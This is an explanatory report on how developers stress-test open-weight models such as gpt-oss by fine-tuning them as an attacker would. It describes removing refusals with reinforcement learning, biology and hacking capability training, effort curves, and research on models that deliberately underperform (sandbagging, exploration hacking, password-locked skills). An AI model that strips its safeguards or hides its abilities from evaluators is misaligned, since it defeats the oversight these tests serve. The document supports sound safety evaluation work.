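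- Would another checkpoint have responded better to the same training?
- When many outside teams try, how often does one of them beat the developer, and by how many points?
- How quickly do new methods raise the score that people can get from unchanged weights?
- If a later test goes badly, can the developer still restrict or withdraw the model?

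## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI had to answer several of these questions in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. The model comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and Wallace and colleagues studied the larger, more capable one.

The gpt-oss weights had no built-in defence against retraining. *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the model. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests but expected determined attackers to undo that training. Its case for release therefore rested mainly on the claim that its own adversarial fine-tuning had failed to give the model dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would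 add little to what people could already do with other open models.

OpenAI uses the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished checkpoint, while the results in the model card come from the release version, so the figures differ slightly.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker introduced earlier is technically skilled and has a seven-figure computing budget, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker also has good reinforcement learning software and can collect training data in a dangerous field.

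That budget is large for fine-tuning. OpenAI reported in the model card that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The price of the final run is then a smaller obstacle to building a rival model than the expertise, data and failed experiments that come before it. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training, so this attacker would probably run short of good data long before running short of chips.

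Wallace and colleagues do not report what their fine-tuning runs cost, and OpenAI left estimating the cost of adversarial fine-tuning to later work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI spent as much as the attacker it imagined could spend.

The study covers two of the three risk areas OpenAI tracks, biology and cybersecurity. The third is AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tested the released model and a version without refusals on self-improvement, but did no training aimed at raising the scores. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss was far from the High level in this area, and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to help because the model had already trained on many software and research problems. Their prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

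### Removing the refusals

In the first kind of training, Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe prompts. After they mildly adjusted the training settings, the model's refusal rate on these prompts was near 0%, and it kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Outsiders can also remove a model's refusals. People had already posted "uncensored" versions of many other open models, and researchers had published several ways of making them. The team used the version without refusals mainly as a comparison for the version with extra training in biology or hacking, so that they could separate the effect of removing refusals from a gain in skill.

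### Training in biology

The second kind of training was meant to raise the model's skill in a dangerous field. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a web browser to teach the model to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. They focused on browsing because OpenAI had earlier found that it substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk.

The training data combined public sets of biology and chemistry questions with OpenAI's own material, including the browsing exercises from Deep Research. The team also made a dataset for finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which the model was furthest behind human experts. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

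They then gave the model four main tests. The long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat, and the tacit-knowledge questions cover things specialists seldom write down. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about mistakes in published protocols. TroubleshootingBench covers similar problems in 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and are not available online.

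| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against humans | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% (experts) | Higher | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42% (median expert); 54% (stronger baseline) | Below both | Lower |
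| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Lower |

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and the browsing tool. An outsider could copy both without much biological expertise, but probably wouldn't have OpenAI's browsing data.

Gpt-oss still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. The final score is consistent with at least two explanations. The model may have been near the limit of its ability, in which case an outsider with better protocol data would gain little. Or the errors o3 invented for the training may have been poor practice for the real test. O3 also scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, though inserting a mistake takes less skill than finding one. If the practice was poor, an outsider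 with better data might gain a good deal.

The human baselines are inexact. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, whereas OpenAI describes it in the model card as the experts' consensus score. The gap between the models and the experts is fairly wide on either description, since every model OpenAI tested also scored below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, the baseline comes from 12 experts, so the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third-best person. The models answered 52 questions, and chance could move a score near 36% by about 13 points either way. On tacit knowledge, the model beat one expert baseline and fell short of the other.

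OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss fell short in biology therefore depended mainly on the two troubleshooting tests. The company also noted that gpt-oss can't read images, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires visual observation. An attacker might get around that limit by using a second model to describe the images.

### Missing biology data and repeated answers

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's original training data and had cut several other biology datasets by about half. An attacker might try to restore the missing material. To estimate roughly how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used on gpt-oss and found the two models did about equally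 well in biology.

This suggests that the cut weakened gpt-oss only slightly, so an attacker might gain little by reversing it. The evidence is indirect because the models differ in other ways and the team did not try the extra pre-training.

OpenAI also tried asking the model each multiple-choice question many times and taking its most common answer. This did not help on the combined set of tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes most of the time.

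### Training on hacking challenges

For cybersecurity, the team collected 264 capture-the-flag challenges in fields such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. The challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. The model worked on an isolated computer with a command line and common security tools. The team kept a set of professional-level challenges out of training for the final test.

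A model trained for too long on a few hundred problems may learn those problems instead of the general skill. Trainers guard against this with early stopping, in which they test the model on separate problems during training and stop when its score no longer improves. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking challenges, for these tests, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other datasets.

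OpenAI also gave the model a browser, which it could have used to cheat because people often post solutions to public challenges. The team had o3 search for websites with solutions, blocked those sites and any page that contained the answer, and saw no cheating.

Training slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. OpenAI reported in the model card that the hacking-trained version scored three percentage points below o3. In both comparisons, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

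The methods that had worked in biology did little for hacking. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of the remaining failures came from the general weaknesses described earlier, such as poor use of time and clumsy use of tools.

Some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide, so training could have produced a real gain of a few points even where the result falls within the interval. The result is still evidence against a large gain from this dataset and method.

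OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an attacker has to link several steps together. Four were easy and one was medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply in the paper that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

A score of zero is good evidence that the model could not carry out such an operation alone, especially as Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all five. It is less useful for measuring the effect of fine-tuning, because a model that went from completing one of an operation's five steps to completing four would still score zero. That model would be far more helpful after fine-tuning to an attacker who could supply the fifth step.

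### Other methods and repeated attempts

After reinforcement learning added so little to the hacking score, the team tried other ways to raise it. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, then repeated this with solutions that gpt-oss had reworded, in case the stronger model's style was hindering the training. They also had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model up to o3's level.

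An attacker can also simply retry. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need to solve 75% of the professional set, using the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, each new attempt adds less, because the model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes.

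OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to pass 75%. To see how much repeated mistakes matter, suppose that p is 20%. If the attempts were independent, the model would pass 75% after seven. For it to need 367, α would have to be about 0.31.

The estimate is rough. According to the model card, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge, so if the curve rests on those runs, 367 is far beyond the data. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, which may overstate what an attacker could achieve. But better tools or training could reduce the number considerably.

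The need for 367 attempts protects some targets more than others. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attacks would probably alert the defenders.

### O3 as a substitute for the danger threshold

OpenAI has never published the scores that would count as High, as METR pointed out in its review, so nobody outside the company can calculate the safety margin. Wallace and colleagues instead compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well (in the earlier notation, S_dev ≤ S_o3 < T).

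The first part of this argument is fairly well supported for cybersecurity, where o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. The support is weaker for biology, where fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on the other three main tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and the two models did about equally well on average. In other evaluations, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

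The argument also does not account for how far o3 was from the threshold. In biology the distance may have been small. METR described o3 as close to High, and less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, and o3 was just below the threshold, a modest improvement by an outsider could have pushed gpt-oss over it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered both o3 and ChatGPT Agent well below High, which left more room for error.

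OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. OpenAI bases such decisions on likely threats and safeguards as well as test results, so a reader can't reconstruct this one from the scores alone.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the capabilities already available to the public. Wallace and colleagues compared it in biology with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, chance could explain the differences. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other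 open models by a statistically significant margin both before and after fine-tuning.

The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. In the four main tests, the rivals also had no browser. The team used special prompts to get past the rivals' refusals but lacked the capacity to put each model through the same full process, so the rivals' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. For example, if gpt-oss scores 50 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 46 without it, gpt-oss seems to add four points. But if the same training would raise the rival to 54, gpt-oss adds nothing on that test.

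The unevenness therefore probably makes gpt-oss look as if it added more to public capabilities than it did. Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In SecureBio's tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model, even when that model could browse.

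Test scores also don't measure practical differences between models. Wallace and colleagues mention that some models may be easier to fine-tune or run than others. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker might prefer it to a model that scores slightly higher but needs more hardware.

OpenAI's answer also depended on timing, because the added risk from releasing gpt-oss fell as other companies released stronger models. DeepSeek's model was the main rival when the work began, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI cited them when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

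In a later version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues described the "net new harm" from the release as limited, but warned against relying only on this kind of comparison. If five developers in turn each release a model three points better than the best one available, public capability rises by 15 points, although no single release looks like a large step. The comparison can support a decision to release, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's fine-tuning sets an upper bound on what outsiders can get from gpt-oss.

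### What the stated attacker might do better

Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model, partly because their datasets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The hacking set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple programs around the model and did no further pre-training.

The attacker they describe could improve on some of this by moving $1 million from computing to expert labour, which would buy 10,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. Much of that work need not look suspicious, because companies have legitimate reasons to pay biologists to correct protocols and security professionals to write exercises. Hiring people for openly harmful work would be harder, and money alone does not guarantee useful data. Still, we can learn little from the study about an attacker who spends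 heavily on data, even though the assumed budget would allow it.

The team also used a narrow range of methods. They mostly added more reinforcement learning to a model that had already had a great deal of it. They tried training on worked solutions only briefly, and only for hacking.

The study gives good evidence about an attacker who follows roughly the same plan as OpenAI with weaker tools and similar data. This attacker could remove the refusals and add browsing, and would probably end up with a model no better than o3. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who has the same budget but better data, a better program around the model or a different training method. In cybersecurity, o3 might be far enough below the High level that even this second attacker's model would not reach it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same is true in biology.

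### Later open-weight models

Thinking Machines Lab's later study of Inkling is comparable to OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Z.AI's safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 would also be comparable only if they included adversarial fine-tuning.

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and advertised that customers could adapt it with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Amazon wrote in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, that it checks another family of models, Nova, against its danger thresholds with "maximal capability assessments". That phrase could refer to strong prompting or to retraining, and it does not establish that Amazon fine-tuned Ergo as an attacker would.

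These newer models have made the comparison with o3 outdated. Amazon published scores for several open models alongside GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than o3. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, Ergo 74.2% and GLM-5.3 69.5%, while GPT-5.5 scored 69.2%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scored 35.7%, Ergo 21.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and GLM-5.3 5.7%. Amazon did not include o3, but open models that match or beat GPT-5.5 on these tasks are almost certainly well ahead of o3.

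Although the tests in Amazon's comparison do not measure hacking or dangerous biology directly, many of them require a model to use tools and keep working through a long task. Weakness at this kind of work held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity. OpenAI's failure to turn gpt-oss into a capable hacker is therefore poor evidence about what someone could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.

A developer releasing a model of this strength can't expect its fine-tuned version to stay below o3. It would have to compare the fine-tuned score directly with a danger threshold, or find a stronger reference model that evaluators have good reason to consider safe to release without safeguards.

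## Whether more data, longer runs and wider search would raise the score

A developer that compares its fine-tuned score directly with a danger threshold needs to know whether the score was still rising when the work stopped. A score of 58 is much better evidence of a limit if it stayed level through the last three doublings of the training data than if the last doubling added four points. An effort curve, which plots measured capability against the amount of fine-tuning data, compute or search used, shows whether the score had levelled off. Saturation is the point on the curve beyond which more of the same effort brings almost no gain.

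### Building an effort curve

The developer first divides its tasks into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set that it doesn't use until the end. Tasks that closely resemble one another belong in the same set, because a model that has trained on one version of a puzzle may solve another from memory.

To measure the effect of data, the developer fine-tunes fresh copies of the model on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. The learning rate and number of steps that suit 1,000 examples may be wrong for 8,000, so each size needs its own small search for good settings. Without that search, the score could level off only because the larger runs had poor settings.

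The length of training needs a separate curve, with each point taken from its own run, planned for 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Testing checkpoints saved during one long run can mislead, because many trainers shrink the learning rate towards zero as a run approaches its planned end. The score then levels off because the model has almost stopped changing.

The last checkpoint may not be the best one. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models that handle both images and text on category names alone temporarily raised a measure of semantic skill on held-out data, from about 13.9 to peaks of roughly 15.6 to 17.7. An attacker can keep the checkpoint from the peak, so the developer should look for it too, using the validation set.

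Search means trying different hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. The developer can plot the best validation score found after 10, 20 and 40 trials. If the best trial used the highest learning rate on the list, the list probably should have included higher ones.

Each point on these curves should come from several runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the order of the examples. Repeats matter most with small datasets. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares ways of recovering a skill that a model is hiding, using 4, 8 or 16 worked examples and five runs at each size. With more examples, the results of full fine-tuning varied less between runs. A developer that trained only once on four examples could easily mistake an unlucky run for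 a limit of the model.

### From a curve to a ceiling

Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 45, and the developer scores 30, 34, 37 and 39.25 after training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. The gains are 4, 3 and 2.25, so each is 0.75 times the one before. If the pattern continues, the score after n doublings from 1,000 examples is

S(n) = 30 + 4 × (1 + 0.75 + … + 0.75^(n−1)) = 46 − 16 × 0.75^n.

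As the last term shrinks towards zero, the score approaches a ceiling of 46. It is 44.8 after nine doublings and 45.1 after ten, so it crosses the threshold at 1,024,000 examples, seven doublings beyond the developer's largest run.

If the first gain is still 4 but each later gain is 0.7 times the one before, the ceiling is 30 + 4/0.3, or about 43.3, and no amount of data raises the score to 45. Yet this curve differs from the previous one by only 0.2 points at 4,000 examples and about half a point at 8,000.

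Few tests can detect a difference this small. With 500 independent questions, the standard error of a score near 39 is about 2.2 points, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 38,000 questions. ProtocolQA, one of the tests OpenAI relied on in its case for gpt-oss, has 108. Using the same questions for every measurement cancels some of the noise in the gains. Averaging over seeds removes some of the chance variation in training, but not the error from having too few questions.

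The gains also need not shrink by a constant factor. Gains of 12/3, 12/4, 12/5 and so on, or 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, match the developer's four scores to within 0.15 points. The sum of these gains has no limit, although a real test score cannot exceed 100. On this curve the score passes 45 at 128,000 examples, an eighth as many as the first curve requires.

| Pattern of gains | 4,000 examples | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1,024,000 | Ceiling |
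|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 0.75 per doubling | 37.0 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Shrink by 0.7 per doubling | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 12/3, 12/4, 12/5, … | 37.0 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 46.0 | 49.2 | None |

A developer that reports a single estimate of where the score would level off leaves out most of the uncertainty. It could resample its questions and training runs many times, fit curves of several plausible shapes to each sample, and report the range of estimates. If that range includes the threshold, the developer has not shown that the score would level off below it.

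The curve can be useful even when it doesn't determine the ceiling. Suppose the developer has good reason to think that no relevant attacker could collect more than 32,000 examples. At that point all three curves are still below 45, about two to four points above the developer's best score. This gap estimates one part of Δ, the allowance for outsiders doing better, and calculating it requires extending the curve by two doublings instead of seven. The estimate assumes that the attacker's examples match the developer's in kind and quality, and that the attacker trains in the same way.

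### Why a plateau in one kind of effort may not last

A data curve shows how the score changes as the dataset grows while the training method and the range of settings stay the same. If the score stops rising, something the developer held fixed may be limiting it.

In an appendix experiment in *TamperBench*, more data raised the score after a wider search had failed to. *TamperBench* used low-rank adapters to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, trying 70 combinations of settings. The best trials scored about 0.63 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Widening the search to include two more optimisers, the algorithms that decide how each error changes the weights, did not improve the score. Increasing the dataset from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best scores to about 0.7. Someone who had only widened the search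 over optimisers might have stopped at 0.63.

Conversely, poor settings can make extra data look useless. *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, a researcher's blog post, describes reinforcement learning that changed a randomly chosen 1% of a model's parameters. At a suitable learning rate, this matched or beat training the whole model. At some other rates, the score stayed at its starting value, so the researcher cancelled the runs. Doubling the data for one of those runs would probably not have raised the score.

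The number of trials needed depends on how rare good settings are. If 5% of the combinations of settings work well, 40 random trials will miss all of them with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%. If only 1% work well, that probability is 67%. For its main results, *TamperBench* used 40 trials for most pairs of model and attack, with learning rates that spanned a factor of 1,000 and runs of 16 to 1,024 steps. Its software concentrates later trials on settings similar to those that have already done well, which should work better than random choice, but it cannot find good settings outside the ranges the researchers set.

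Research on defences against fine-tuning shows the risk of relying on a single team's settings. According to *TamperBench*, researchers who propose such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but other teams' tests have found that the best withstand only several hundred. It also cites a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, *On evaluating the durability of safeguards for open-weight LLMs*, as evidence that unreliable tests had led to conclusions that others later contested or overturned. In these cases, the plateau in the attack's results reflected the defenders' choice of attack. These studies concern refusals, and a dangerous skill may be harder to obtain. But a developer that tests its own model faces the same risk of stopping at a plateau when another team's settings would have raised the score further.

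The search also has to select for settings that preserve the model's abilities as well as remove its refusals. When *TamperBench* searched only for the settings that made Qwen3-8B most compliant, full fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59% to 18%. A developer that removed refusals this way and then measured the model's biology skills would get a low score because the fine-tuning had damaged the model.

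Changing the training method can raise the score more than adding data. The study of hidden skills with 4 to 16 examples tested a technique that targets networks of attention heads, the components through which a model relates words to one another. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, this technique did better with four examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen, so increasing the data for full fine-tuning from four examples to sixteen would not have revealed the higher score. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploration Hacking* that a model could also deliberately underperform during reinforcement learning, making its score level off below what it can achieve.

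### Surfacing a skill and teaching one

It is fairly clear that enough effort can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. For a dangerous skill, the effect of more effort depends largely on whether the model already has the skill. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill that the model learned in pre-training but doesn't normally show, or it may have to teach the skill from scratch. The model can start with the same low score in either case.

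Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell them apart by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and an answer to which it gave 1/16 costs four. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

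EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where EDL is the excess description length, ℓᵢ is the cost of example i when the model first meets it, and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples.

Suppose a model needs 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode five training answers in turn, and the finished model needs one bit for each new answer. The EDL is the total of 8 bits minus the 5 bits the finished model would need for five answers, or 3 bits. It is low because one example was enough to show the model which of its existing skills to use. If the model had needed 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 bits, the EDL would be 17 − 5, or 12 bits, because the model was still learning from the later examples. Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training surfaces an existing skill, but it may rise first if training teaches a new one.

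The reason for the rise also explains why an early plateau can mislead. Some tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge, and a model that has most of them may still fail. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons that arrive at random. If there are 100 pieces and each example contains one, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. Suppose each test problem requires ten of the pieces. After 50 examples the model has seen about 39% of the pieces and solves almost no problems, and after 100 it still solves only about 1%. It then solves about 24% after 200 examples and 83% after 400. A developer that stopped at 100 examples would see a nearly flat curve and wrongly conclude that more data would not help.

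A plateau in a model's test score can be misleading. The model may first learn the format the test expects and only later learn to answer correctly, so its score could jump, level off and then rise again. Scoring only the answer itself, without the surrounding format, makes this false plateau easier to recognise.

Fine-tuning can surface a model's latent abilities by changing very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Across several model families and sizes, the results fit a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and then flattens.

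If a dangerous skill behaves this way, a developer should get close to the highest possible score quickly, and so should an attacker with little data. But the study measured progress against the score full fine-tuning reached. If full fine-tuning reached 60 and better training could have reached 75, a method that closed 95% of the gap to 60 would seem to have little room left to improve, even though it was still far from 75.

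*Bits That Count*, a follow-up for ICML 2026, found that surfacing a skill the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also report that for taught skills, low-rank adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning once they had to store more than roughly one bit per trainable parameter. A developer that used small adapters to save money might therefore reach a plateau caused by the adapter's limited capacity, and an outsider who trained all the weights could go further.

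Some evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model a new skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned mathematics only from error-free solutions and so never learned to correct a mistake. Training it afterwards with low-rank adapters failed to add the skill, and so did full fine-tuning, unless it ran for about as long as the original pre-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It takes this as a sign that the skill was already in the pretrained weights, and concludes that pre-training limits what later training can achieve.

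This conclusion would favour the upper-bound claim, because a developer and an outsider starting from the same weights would face the same limit. But the success of a small dataset shows only that this particular skill was easy to bring out. An outsider can also continue pre-training. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had a computing budget of the same order as the estimated cost of the model's original training run, so an outsider might be able to afford a very long run.

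An attacker also does not have to teach the whole skill with dangerous data. In one experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught models multiplication in a different notation. The models then learned the target task as if they already had the skill and training only brought it out, and the information threshold fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. An attacker might use plentiful harmless data to teach a model general laboratory reasoning or software debugging, and then need only a few dangerous examples. A developer that increased only the amount of dangerous data could miss this route.

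The method cannot yet give developers the ceiling they want. Donoway and colleagues list predicting ceilings from early data as an open question. Their measure depends on the training algorithm, varies from one sample of data to another, and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. The experiments they describe used models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the models for which developers most need a ceiling.

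### Tests in which researchers know the ceiling

A developer cannot normally check whether its plateau is the model's real limit. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this check possible by deliberately hiding models' skills. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not, then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password. They measured how much skill there was to recover by scoring the models with the password.

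On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. This supports the idea that developers can surface existing skills with little data if their demonstrations are good.

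When the demonstrations were poor, scores levelled off below the known ceiling, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. A similar gap appeared when the task was to explain mistakes in computer code, even though the demonstrations were high-quality reference explanations. The gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong version of the model whose behaviour the researchers had hidden, probably because those answers were easier for the locked model to imitate.

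A developer can therefore add data until the score stops rising and still be well below the model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made this point about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem becomes harder to avoid as models become more capable than the people and older models that supply the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning can avoid relying on poor demonstrations because it only needs a way to recognise correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often recovered most of the hidden coding skill if the locked model already answered correctly often enough. In mathematics, a model that imitated the very weak Pythia-1B rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward, so it improved much less. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on answers of middling quality often fixed this. That first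 round worked best when the researchers stopped it earlier than the validation score indicated, so a developer that optimised each stage separately could get a worse overall result.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later tested more techniques on models with password-protected skills. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt, or writing the start of its answer for it, worked reasonably well. Directly altering its internal activity was not effective.

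Skills that researchers have hidden are probably easier to recover than skills that training never led the model to show. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their strong models on the task before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had been locked since the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They caution that their results provide little evidence about fine-tuning that adds a skill the model lacks.

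### What a convincing saturation result would contain

Taken together, these experiments suggest what a developer would have to produce before others could treat its plateau as the model's limit:

- separate curves for data, length of training and search, each covering several doublings
- a second data curve at the best settings found, and others with a different source of data and a different training method
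- results from several seeds at each important point, on tasks that played no part in training or in the choice of settings
- a range of estimated ceilings, from several shapes of curve, that lies wholly below the danger threshold
- a check that the same procedure can recover or teach a skill when the researchers know what score is possible

To check how well a team can recover hidden skills, a developer could lock a harmless skill behind a password and ask the team to recover it without the password. If the team recovers only half of the skill, its failure to find a dangerous skill is weak evidence that the model has none. Success would show that the team can bring out skills the model already has, but not that it can teach new ones. To test teaching, the developer could pick a harmless skill that the model lacks but another model of similar size has, and measure how much of the gap the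 team can close by training.

This work can be done without trying every combination of settings. Trying 40 settings at each of four dataset sizes, and repeating the best setting at each size with two more seeds, takes 168 runs. The supply of good tasks may be a tighter limit. OpenAI's 264 hacking challenges for gpt-oss would have allowed a curve from 33 to 264 examples, only three doublings.

The developer can also test its curve by predicting the next point before it runs the experiment. In the earlier example, the three curves predict scores of 40.9, 40.1 and 41.4 at 16,000 examples. These are too close for an ordinary test to distinguish, so a result near 41 would not show which ceiling is right. But a score of 48 on a test with 500 questions would be well above all three predictions. The developer would then know, before releasing the model, that it had already passed the threshold.

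## Which version of the model is fine-tuned

An effort curve describes training from one checkpoint, and the same data and search could give a higher or lower curve from another. A developer usually has at least three checkpoints to choose from: the base model, the safety-trained release version and a helpful-only model without refusals. The possible causes of a low score depend on the checkpoint, and outsiders cannot obtain every checkpoint.

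### Refusals that look like inability

When the release version fails a dangerous task, the score doesn't show whether the model was unable or unwilling. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test every model with and without its safety measures. They illustrated the point with four models from 2024. To estimate knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, harmless enough that the public versions almost never refused them. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

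OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with about 10–15% of the 39 unsafe requests. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 scored 70–75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55%. The two models therefore seemed about equally safe to a user, but their knowledge scores differed by at least 15 points. If 60% were the danger threshold, Bowen and colleagues would accept o1 behind an interface its developer controls, but not as a download. The refusal rates are rough because there were only 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues present the figures as an illustration.

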